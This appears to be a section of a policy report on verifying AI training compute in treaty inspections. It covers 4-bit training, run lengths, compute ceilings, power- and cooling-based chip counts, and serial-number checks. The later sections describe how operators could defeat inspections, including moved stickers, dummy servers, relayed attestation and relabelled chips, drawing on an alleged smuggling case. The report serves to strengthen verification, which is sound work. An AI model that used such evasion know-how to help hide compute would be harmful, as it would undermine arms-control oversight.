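Shorter number formats cause more rounding errors, which can make a model worse or ruin the run. Researchers measure the damage by comparing the model's loss, the prediction error that training reduces, with that of a model trained in a longer format. Nvidia tested 4-bit training on a 12-billion-weight model in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), then extended the method to mixtures of experts in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and to its largest model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compare ways of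 training in 4 bits.

| Source | Active weights | Tokens | Extra loss in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end (against FP8) |
| *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 0.6% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 55 billion | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
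| Agrusa and colleagues | 3 billion | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 0.16 trillion | 0.87% with the best method |

The comparisons are with BF16 unless the table gives another format. Differences of this size have little effect on a model's abilities. Nvidia's 12-billion-weight model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when trained in NVFP4 and 62.62% when trained in FP8. The NVFP4 version did slightly worse at coding.

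Nemotron 3 Ultra matters most for inspectors because of its size. Its pretraining took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion), twice as much as Beam's. The evidence on its loss is less direct than for the smaller models, because Nvidia did not train a second copy from start to finish in BF16. Instead, it switched copies to BF16 at three points and trained each on 74 billion more tokens. The run also became unstable at one stage, but switching to BF16 did not fix this, so the 4-bit format apparently did not cause it.

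Nobody in these studies trained a large model entirely in 4 bits. When Agrusa and colleagues tried it with their 8-billion-weight model, the run broke down after 300 billion tokens. Nvidia's method keeps about 15% of the layers in a longer format, which costs more speed than it might seem. If 15% of a Rubin's arithmetic stays in BF16 and the rest runs in NVFP4, the combined rate in units of 10^15 FLOP/s is:

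1 ÷ (0.15 ÷ 4 + 0.85 ÷ 35) = 16

This is less than half of the NVFP4 peak and a little below the GPU's FP8 peak of 17.5. If the operator runs the sensitive layers in an 8-bit format instead, which Nvidia also suggests, the combined rate rises to 30, or 87% of the NVFP4 peak.

Real gains can be smaller still. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that pretraining a 4-billion-weight model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 was only about 20% faster than in BF16. On the Nvidia generation before Rubin, the NVFP4 peak is four to six times the BF16 peak. Larger models may benefit more, because matrix multiplication takes up more of their training time.

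For the compute ceiling, the team should still rate the Rubins in NVFP4. Nvidia has trained a large model in that format with little loss of quality, so the team can't rule out that another competent operator could do the same. Allowing for the sensitive layers would lower the hall's ceiling by only about 12% and would make the estimate depend on a method that may soon improve. FP8 is the better choice for the plausible run size.

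A shorter format lets the operator finish training a given model sooner, but it doesn't change how many FLOP the training requires. The Commission tells developers to count operations of every precision equally, so Nemotron 3 Ultra would have the same training compute under EU rules if Nvidia had trained it in BF16.

### How long runs last

Most published training runs last from a few weeks to a few months. The main phase of EngGPT2's training took about 23 days. Beam's pretraining took 22 days, its mid-training about four days, and its reinforcement learning about four weeks. In 2024, Epoch AI put the training run of the largest Llama 3.1 model at 72 days and speculated that GPT-4's took about 100 days.

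Sources sometimes disagree about a run's length, and the formula can help decide between them. Wan and colleagues say the Llama run took 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI puts the run's size at 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta would have needed 53% utilization to do that much computation in 54 days, but only 40% in 72 days, which falls within the 38–43% it reported.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. The argument goes back to Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*. A developer who needs a model by a certain date can start now, or wait and use better chips and algorithms for a shorter time. Suppose that what a developer can achieve per day of training grows at a continuous rate g per year, and that a run keeps the technology it started with. A run that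 starts at time s and ends at time T then achieves an amount proportional to:

e^(g × s) × (T − s)

This is largest when the run lasts T − s = 1/g years. If only chips improve, waiting gains little, so the longest sensible run is long. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a post that disputes the argument, calculates a limit of 42.6 months from a hardware growth rate of 0.281. Algorithms improve much faster. Epoch AI currently estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year and that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year. This makes g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.4 and the longest sensible run 8.6 months, with a wide uncertainty interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

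An inspection team should not treat nine months as a limit on L. Nine months is the best length for a developer who can buy new chips freely, but a state under a treaty may not be able to do that. If its chips stay the same and only algorithms improve, the same calculation gives 11 months. The calculation also assumes that a run keeps its original technology, which is becoming less realistic. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, and Reflection changed the number of GPUs training Beam several times during reinforcement learning without losing progress. An operator who wants to stay below a limit on computing speed also has a reason to use fewer chips for longer.

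### Looking back and looking ahead

The right value of L depends on whether the team wants to know about training runs that may already have happened in the hall or ones that could happen there next.

For past training, L can't be longer than the time since the chips first had power and a working network, and that date usually differs between parts of a hall. Suppose the H100s have been running for 400 days and the Rubins for 60. In FP8, the H100s could have performed 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and the Rubins 6.5 × 10^26, so the retrospective ceiling is 1.7 × 10^27. Applying 400 days to the whole hall would give 5.4 × 10^27, about three times the correct ceiling. Since the Rubins provide 80% of the hall's FP8 rate, their start date is the most important one to check. An operator who claims that the Rubins arrived a month later than they did hides 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

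In a forecast, L is the period the team has chosen, and more chips may arrive before it ends. If the operator received another 100 Rubin racks halfway through a 90-day period, the FP8 ceiling would rise by 40%.

A training run can span several inspection periods, because an operator can save a half-trained model, let the inspectors count the chips, and resume training the next day. If a treaty limits the total compute used to train a model, the inspectors therefore have to add up the ceilings for all the periods in which the training could have taken place. A nine-month run could exceed the limit even if each of three successive 90-day estimates was below it.

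### How many of the chips one run can use

A training run usually doesn't use the whole cluster. Reflection kept 8 of the 72 GPUs in each rack out of its main training job to replace failed machines and do less important work. The same practice would leave the hall with 6,400 Rubins for a run and lower its FP8 rate by 9%. Epoch AI guessed in 2024 that a company might devote as much as 80% of its total capacity to training when a large run starts.

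The network also limits training runs. In Beam's racks, each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the other GPUs in its rack, but only 0.05 terabytes (400 gigabits) per second with GPUs in other racks. Reflection kept the parts of the work that need the most communication inside single racks. If inspectors find no fast connection between the H100s and the Rubins, a pretraining run probably used one group or the other. This inference is more useful for past runs than for future ones, because the operator can lay new cables after the inspectors leave. The compute ceiling should therefore count every chip.

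Mixing chip generations is less of an obstacle in reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into making the attempts. Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for Beam's reinforcement learning, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating attempts for each GPU that updated the weights. This stage used more than twice as many GPU-days as pretraining. The GPUs that generate attempts don't have to work in step with those that train, so the hall's operator could generate attempts on the H100s and train on the Rubins.

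Generating synthetic data can account for most of a training run's official compute, because the compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, including for discarded samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, and training on it takes 6. If the same model does both, generation accounts for 200 of every 260 FLOP, or 77%. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, which would seem to include the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. Developers don't have to count the compute used to train a separate model that does the grading.

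Chips that only generated text may still have contributed to a forbidden model, so the inspection team can't exclude the H100s from its estimate just because the operator uses them "for inference". But generating text uses little of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so a run with a lot of reinforcement learning will probably have a utilization well below 40%.

### The example hall over 30, 90 and 180 days

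The table shows the formula's results for all 23,200 chips, in units of 10^26 FLOP. In the NVFP4 rows, the Rubins use NVFP4 and the H100s use FP8.

| Format and utilization | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 100% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| BF16, 40% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| FP8, 100% | 4.1 | 12 | 25 |
| FP8, 40% | 1.6 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| NVFP4 on Rubins, 100% | 7.4 | 22 | 44 |
| NVFP4 on Rubins, 40% | 2.9 | 8.8 | 18 |

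Over 90 days, the compute ceiling is 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and a plausible training run using FP8 at 40% utilization is 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP. NVFP4 at the same utilization would allow a run almost twice as large, but no published run comes close to that performance in 4-bit precision.

An ordinary operator might achieve far less. Over the 21.9 days of its pretraining, Beam used 13% of its GPUs' BF16 peak after all losses. At the same utilization, the hall would produce 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a fiftieth of the ceiling. Its operator could truthfully tell inspectors that it has never come near 10^26 FLOP, even though the hardware allows twenty times that amount.

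### Days to reach a threshold

To find out how soon the hall could pass a threshold, the team solves the formula for time:

days = threshold ÷ (N × H × U × 86,400)

| Format and utilization | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 40% | 6.5 days | 65 days | 648 days |
| FP8, 40% | 1.8 days | 18 days | 184 days |
| FP8, 100% | 18 hours | 7.3 days | 73 days |
| NVFP4 on Rubins, 100% | 10 hours | 4.1 days | 41 days |

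The team has little to decide at the low thresholds. A training run in the hall could pass 10^24 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues propose a ban, in less than five hours in FP8 at 40% utilization. No realistic schedule of visits would help, so the agreement would have to restrict the hall itself or monitor what it runs. The assumptions matter a great deal at 10^27 FLOP, the limit proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Even with a highly skilled operator, a run that started on the day of the visit could not pass this limit within 41 days, and it would plausibly need about six months.

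These times are for a model trained from scratch. An operator can also start from a model that somebody else has trained, and the Commission counts the compute used to train that model toward the new model's total. For example, Nvidia has released the weights of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was pretrained with 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. An operator who continued training it in the hall would need at most another 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In FP8 at 40% utilization, that would take 15 hours, compared with 44 hours from scratch.

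## Power and cooling as a check on the chip count

The calculations so far assume that the declared counts of 16,000 H100s and 7,200 Rubins are correct. Inspectors can check these counts against electricity use, which does not depend on labels or serial numbers. An H100 at full load draws 700 W and turns it into heat, so the building needs enough wiring to deliver the power and enough cooling to remove the heat. A B200 disguised as an H100 can draw up to 1,000 W, so a row of them at full load would use about 40% more power than the inventory implies.

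The capacity of the power supply limits how many chips can run at once, while a meter shows how much equipment is running when the reading is taken. A high reading proves that hardware is present. Idle chips draw much less than their maximum power, so a data center with a low reading could still have many of them.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips in a data center with this formula:

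chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and losses in the power supply. Chip power is the maximum power draw of a single accelerator. Server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the combined power of its accelerators. IT overhead accounts for switches, storage and management computers outside the AI servers.

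Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for all chips, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 NVL72. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment*, a guide to building H100 clusters, supports a similar value. In its 127-server example cluster, the servers account for 90% of peak IT power, so the overhead is 1.11.

For GB200 NVL72 racks, the two overheads multiply to 1.74. Epoch AI also uses that factor for servers with other companies' chips, although it comes from an Nvidia design. For H100 servers, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses a factor of 1.82, which is the ratio of an eight-GPU server's maximum draw (10.2 kW) to the GPUs' share of it (5.6 kW). Epoch AI says this factor also covers network switches and storage, but the server alone accounts for all of it. Inspectors should therefore still multiply by the IT overhead, which brings the total to 1.45 kW per H100.

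The table gives the results for four Nvidia systems. The rack ratings come from the server makers Supermicro (GB200) and Lenovo (GB300), and from Nvidia's power-management documentation (Vera Rubin). The last column includes the IT overhead of 1.14.

| System | Chip power (kW) | Server or rack power (kW) | Server overhead | IT power per chip (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, eight-GPU server | 0.7 | 10.2 | 1.82 | 1.45 |
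| GB200 NVL72 rack | 1.2 | 132 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 1.4 | 136 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 2.3 | 227 | 1.37 | 3.59 |

Server overhead varies enough between generations to affect the chip count. Applying the GB200's combined factor of 1.74 to a Rubin GPU would give 4.0 kW per chip and a count about 10% too low. Chip power can also change before a product ships. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had raised Rubin's maximum by 500 W, to 2,300 W. If the inspectors know the rating of the whole rack, they should use that and skip the server overhead.

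For a single rack, the team leaves out the IT overhead because most switches and storage are in other racks. A rack with 40.8 kW of H100 servers, at 1.275 kW per GPU, holds 32 GPUs. The same method works for a busbar, a metal conductor that feeds a row of racks. A busbar that can deliver 2.27 MW can supply either ten Vera Rubin racks, with 720 GPUs in total, or about 1,780 H100s.

A substation also powers the cooling, so the team must first divide the substation's capacity by the PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of total facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. With a PUE of 1.2, a 60 MW substation leaves 50 MW for IT equipment, enough for 34,400 H100s or 13,900 Rubins. With a PUE of 1.4, the same substation can power only 29,500 H100s or 11,900 Rubins.

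Peak PUE is the right ratio for equipment ratings. For a year's electricity bills, the team should use the average PUE, which is usually lower because cooling takes less power outside the hottest days. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Using a PUE of 1.2 on Google's annual bill would therefore understate its IT consumption by 9%.

### Rack density and chip generation

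A rack's power also helps identify the chips inside it. SemiAnalysis puts a rack of ordinary servers at up to 12 kW, a rack of air-cooled H100 servers at about 40 kW, and a GB200 NVL72 rack at about 120 kW. Supermicro gives a slightly higher operating range of 125–135 kW for the GB200 rack. The Vera Rubin rack draws 227 kW, more than five times as much as a full rack of H100s.

Racks that draw much more than 40 kW need liquid cooling, and inspectors can see the pipes. In Lenovo's GB300 rack, liquid removes 118 kW of heat and air removes the remaining 18 kW, so the rack needs both pipes and fans. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack for 100% liquid cooling, with no fans in its compute trays, so a rack that blows hot air out of the back is probably not a Vera Rubin rack.

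Power density is weaker evidence when a rack is only partly full. Nvidia's guide allows one, two or four H100 servers per rack, for 10.2, 20.4 or 40.8 kW. With only one server, an H100 rack draws no more than a rack of ordinary servers. Rubin GPUs also come in eight-GPU servers that draw about 24 kW each, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi. A rack with one of these servers draws less power than a full rack of H100s but has more than twice the FP8 rate. The Rubin servers need liquid cooling, so pipes leading to a low-power rack are a reason to look inside.

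Inspectors can't rule out liquid-cooled racks just because a building has no cooling towers. Supermicro sells units that transfer up to 240 kW from a rack's liquid loop to the air, for data centers without a water supply.

### FLOP/s per megawatt

The main weakness of power as a check is that the same number of megawatts can support very different amounts of compute. Nvidia's example data center, with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in FP8, runs on 100 MW. The next table compares this example with three calculations from the power figures above. The calculations assume that all 100 MW goes to IT equipment and that every chip can draw its maximum power.

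| Chips in 100 MW | Number | FP8 (10^20 FLOP/s) | BF16 (10^20 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 68,800 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 47,900 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Rubin at full power | 27,800 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Rubin, Nvidia's configuration | 40,000 | 7.0 | 1.6 |

Nvidia's Rubin configuration has five times the FP8 rate of the H100s. The gap is probably larger, because Nvidia describes the design as using a fixed power supply for the whole site, which would include cooling. If the H100s' 100 MW also had to cover cooling at a PUE of 1.2, it would support only 57,300 of them, and their combined FP8 rate would be a sixth of the Rubins'. In BF16, the newest chips have a much smaller advantage, and Rubins at full power do slightly worse than B200s.

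The 40,000 Rubins would fill 556 racks, which at 227 kW each would need 126 MW before counting other equipment. Nvidia fits them into 100 MW by limiting their power. Its MaxLPS system combines efficient warm-water cooling with software that shifts power between racks as demand changes. Nvidia says this allows up to 40% more GPUs on the same supply. The method depends on some GPUs needing less than their maximum while others need more. Nvidia notes that training leaves less room for this than inference, so 40,000 Rubins in 100 MW may not sustain 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s during a training run.

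Other designs for the same GPU support fewer GPUs per megawatt. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, so 100 MW would support about 23,000. An inspection team that knows the power supply and the chip model could therefore still get the number of GPUs wrong by a factor of 1.7.

For an upper bound, the team should use the highest figure, Nvidia's 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt. A data center would then need at least 14 MW to exceed Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, and 1.4 MW to exceed the 10^19 that Miotti and colleagues propose. Power can't be used to check the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, since chips with that combined rate could run on 4.5 kW. These minimums fall as chips become more efficient. For systems several years ahead, Epoch AI assumes FLOP/s per watt will keep growing by a factor of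 1.26 a year.

### How accurate cooling estimates are

A team that can't read the meters can estimate IT power from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI does this with satellite images, which it also uses to find data centers. It measures the cooling units and the fans on them, then estimates each unit's capacity with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

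The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit document.

Epoch AI had true cooling capacities for only two sites, and its estimates for both were nearly perfect. For other sites, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of reference values, such as estimates of IT power from the number of chips. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. Its additional analysis suggests that 80% of IT power estimates will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimates based on product specifications can be off by up to a factor of two, because a unit's capacity depends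 on how the operator runs it.

Identifying the type of cooling equipment matters more than measuring its exact size. Epoch AI initially estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin because it applied its model for cooling towers, which cool water by evaporation, to units that were air-cooled condensers. It noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but it might have missed an error of 50%. Inspectors on site can avoid this mistake by reading the equipment's nameplates. Some buildings have no cooling equipment that can be measured from above. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips.

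Several independent sources can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building at 103 MW, a figure from the developer Crusoe, so the peak PUE is 147/103, or 1.43. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, also 103 MW each.

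At 2.09 kW per chip, 103 MW is enough for 49,300 B200s, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI expected in the first building. At the same PUE, the lowest and highest of the six power estimates would give 47,000 and 64,000.

### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Converting power capacity to a chip count is harder for chips that Nvidia didn't make. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded the north zone because it had far fewer cooling towers than the other two, which suggested that its servers were not powerful enough for AI. In the other zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment and used a model to estimate their combined IT capacity at 286 MW.

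Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. In one image, water vapor seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" around the fans showed that they were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three buildings were running and expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 MW for the three running buildings and 216 MW for all four. The 216 MW figure is about 76% of the 286 MW that the cooling could support, because Epoch AI adjusts for the reported share of racks in use in the Horinger area. Without this adjustment, the estimate would include chips for racks that are probably empty.

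Satellite images don't show which chips are inside the building. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips, which works out to 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the total would only move to 58,000 or 113,000, so much of the uncertainty probably comes from the type and number of chips per megawatt. An inspector inside the building could remove most of that uncertainty in a day by reading labels and counting servers.

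Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with 1,240 at Abilene. This 2.6-fold difference matches the finding in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 performs 2.6 times as many FLOP per watt as Huawei's 910C system. A team that assumed Nvidia's efficiency for the Huawei chips at Horinger would therefore overestimate the site's compute by more than a factor of two.

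Even 81,000 H100-equivalents is a generous estimate of training capacity. It counts each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, based on 8-bit operations. If Huawei's customers train in BF16, each 910C equals only 0.4 of an H100 running in FP8, and all 105,000 equal 42,000 H100s.

### Why the power supply and the chip count can disagree

Data centers have duplicate power feeds so that a failure doesn't stop the servers, and inspectors who add up the capacity of every feed will overestimate the number of chips. An H100 server has six power supplies and needs four of them to run. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* therefore calls for three circuits per rack, each able to carry half the peak load. Three of the circuits Nvidia prefers can deliver a total of 65 kW to a rack that needs 40.8 kW. A larger type of circuit in the same guide brings the total to 98 kW, which is enough to run H100 servers with 77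 GPUs, though the rack holds only 32.

The same mistake is possible inside the rack. The six power supplies in an Nvidia H100 server can each deliver 3.3 kW, a total of 19.8 kW, which is almost twice what the server can draw. A GB200 rack from Supermicro has eight 33 kW power shelves, but half are spares, so the usable total is 132 kW instead of 264 kW.

Spare capacity can be even larger for a whole site, because operators often build the power supply before they install the chips. At Abilene, the second of two substations looked complete in late July 2026. The two together could supply about 1.2 GW, enough for all eight buildings, but Epoch AI counted only four as operational. Estimates of a site's power based on its backup generators can instead be too low. Operators often install enough generators to carry the full load, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly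 have much less backup capacity.

Some of the power goes to racks without training chips. Nvidia's standard Vera Rubin cluster, called a POD, has 40 racks, but its 1,152 Rubin GPUs fill only 16 of them. The other 24 hold ordinary processors, storage, network switches, and Groq chips that speed up text generation (James, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*). Assuming 72 GPUs in every rack would give 2,880 GPUs, two and a half times the true number. The IT overhead of 1.14 is also too low for such a cluster if the other racks draw substantial power.

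Duplicate feeds, spare capacity, empty racks and ordinary servers all make the estimate too high, which is safe if the team wants an upper bound. Power capping makes it too low. For sites that use MaxLPS, Nvidia advises operators to size the wiring and cooling at the rack for the highest GPU power setting, but the building's main water loop for a lower one. Dividing the water loop's capacity by 227 kW per rack would therefore undercount the racks. If the lower setting is 190 kW, the bottom of the range that 2CRSi gives for the rack, the count would miss one rack in six.

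### The example facility's expected power

If the declaration is correct, the hall should be able to draw the following amounts:

| Declared chips | Equipment | Server power (MW) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 H100s | 2,000 servers at 10.2 kW | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| 7,200 Rubins | 100 racks at 227 kW | 22.7 | 25.9 |
| Total | | 43.1 | 49.1 |

With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the whole facility would need 59 to 69 MW. If the operator caps the Rubins at 2.5 kW per GPU, as in Nvidia's 100 MW design, IT power falls to about 41 MW. A supply of only 30 MW would mean that much of the declared hardware is missing or that it can't all run at once.

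A match would be weak evidence of which chips are in the hall. The same 49.1 MW could run 33,800 H100s, for a total of 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s in FP8, or 13,700 Rubins, for a total of 2.4 × 10^20. Horinger has about the same 8-bit rate as the example hall but uses 170 MW.

An estimate from the cooling equipment would be even less precise. It could be off by a factor of up to 1.4, so a correct declaration would be consistent with estimates from 35 to 69 MW. If the 16,000 H100s are certain and only the number of Rubin racks is in doubt, this range corresponds to 46 to 176 racks. The hall's FP8 rate could then be between 9 × 10^19 and 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which could put it above or below Aguirre's limit.

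Meters inside the hall are much more useful. Nvidia recommends rack power units that operators can monitor remotely, and according to the H100 guide, servers run at or near their peak continuously during AI work. The inspectors can ask the operator to run a demanding program without power limits, then compare each rack's reading with its declared contents. A full H100 rack should draw close to 40.8 kW. If a rack declared as one draws 55 kW, the inspectors should open it, even if every chip inside is labeled "H100".

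## Serial numbers, relabelled chips and smuggled chips

Inspectors usually identify chips by serial number. They read the number off the hardware and look it up in the operator's inventory and, if the maker cooperates, in the maker's sales records. The number appears in several places, and it is much easier to fake in some than in others.

| Identifier | How inspectors read it | Chips that have it | What a match shows | How an operator could fake it |
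|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a box, server or rack | By eye or with a scanner | All | The maker sold a server with this number to the recorded buyer | Print a new sticker or move an old one |
| Serial number on a circuit board | By eye, after opening the server | All | The maker sold this board to the recorded buyer | Re-mark the board |
| Identifier stored in the chip | With software, such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi tool | All current data center chips | The number that the software displays is in the sales records | Change the software |
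| Cryptographic attestation | By sending the chip a random number to sign | Nvidia's H100 and its successors, including Rubin | A genuine chip of this model answered just now | Pass the question to a chip elsewhere, or extract the chip's key |

A sticker that matches the sales records shows only that the maker once sold an item with that number to that buyer. The item may not work, the sticker may have been moved from another item, and the operator may have other chips. Stickers are still useful because they are quick to read. The example hall has 2,000 H100 servers, and its 100 Rubin racks contain 1,800 trays of four GPUs each. At ten seconds per scan, one inspector could read all 3,800 stickers in about eleven hours.

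Attestation gives much better evidence. At the factory, Nvidia puts a different secret key in each chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspectors check the signature against Nvidia's certificate. The operator can't reuse an old signature because the number is new each time. If 23,200 different chips return valid signatures, the operator has access to at least that many genuine chips. There may be more, because the inspectors can't test chips they don't know about.

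The chips that answer may not be in the hall, because a server can forward the random number over the network to a chip in another building and return its signature. To prevent this, the inspectors can disconnect the server from the network and attach only their own laptop. Tee and Happel write in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. They suggest recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead, and their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Inspectors would have to measure a chip on one visit to recognize it on the next.

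Older chips are another problem. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his inspection system needs. Attestation also depends on the chipmaker's honesty, because a government that could order Nvidia or Huawei to issue false certificates could make a disguised chip pass inspection.

### The Supermicro case

The best-documented attempt to defeat label checks is alleged in a US indictment of March 2026. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer of the servers involved, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a Californian company. The account below comes from the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which summarizes the indictment. Everything in it is an allegation unless a defendant has admitted it.

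Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The three allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False records named the Southeast Asian company as the final user.

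The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that all the servers together contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost 1.8 times the computing power of the example hall.

According to the indictment, the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the servers, so the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. They staged some in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025, then reused some of those for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial number stickers,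 and repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded them doing this.

On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He worked on the dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection, according to the indictment. A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

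On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted servers partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, and its customers.

Inspectors had reason to distrust serial number labels well before December 2025. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. In another smuggling case, one defendant allegedly helped organize sham inspections, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

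A serial number check can't detect this fraud because the numbers are real and match the sales records. Switching on a few servers would have exposed the replicas, since a server that doesn't work can't report an identifier or sign a random number. Advance notice of the inspection also allegedly gave the defendants time to prepare the warehouse.

The replicas made it look as if the servers were still there. But the operator of a suspected training site usually wants to make a data center look smaller or weaker than it is. Non-working servers wouldn't help with that, so the operator would hide racks or put the labels of weaker chips on stronger ones. A state that had moved its declared chips to a secret site, however, might fill the declared hall with replicas. Inspectors therefore need to check both that the declared chips work and that they are no faster than their labels imply.

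### The effect of false labels on the estimate

The Justice Department alleges that people working for Benlin Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, removed Nvidia's labels from GPUs in US warehouses and replaced them with labels bearing the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The false labels were meant to support export paperwork that described the GPUs as generic computer parts. An inspector would probably notice an unknown brand, so an operator trying to mislead a treaty inspection would do better to relabel its chips as a weaker Nvidia model.

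For the estimate, a false label is an error in the peak rate:

hidden rate = number of relabeled chips × (true peak rate − peak rate of the model on the label)

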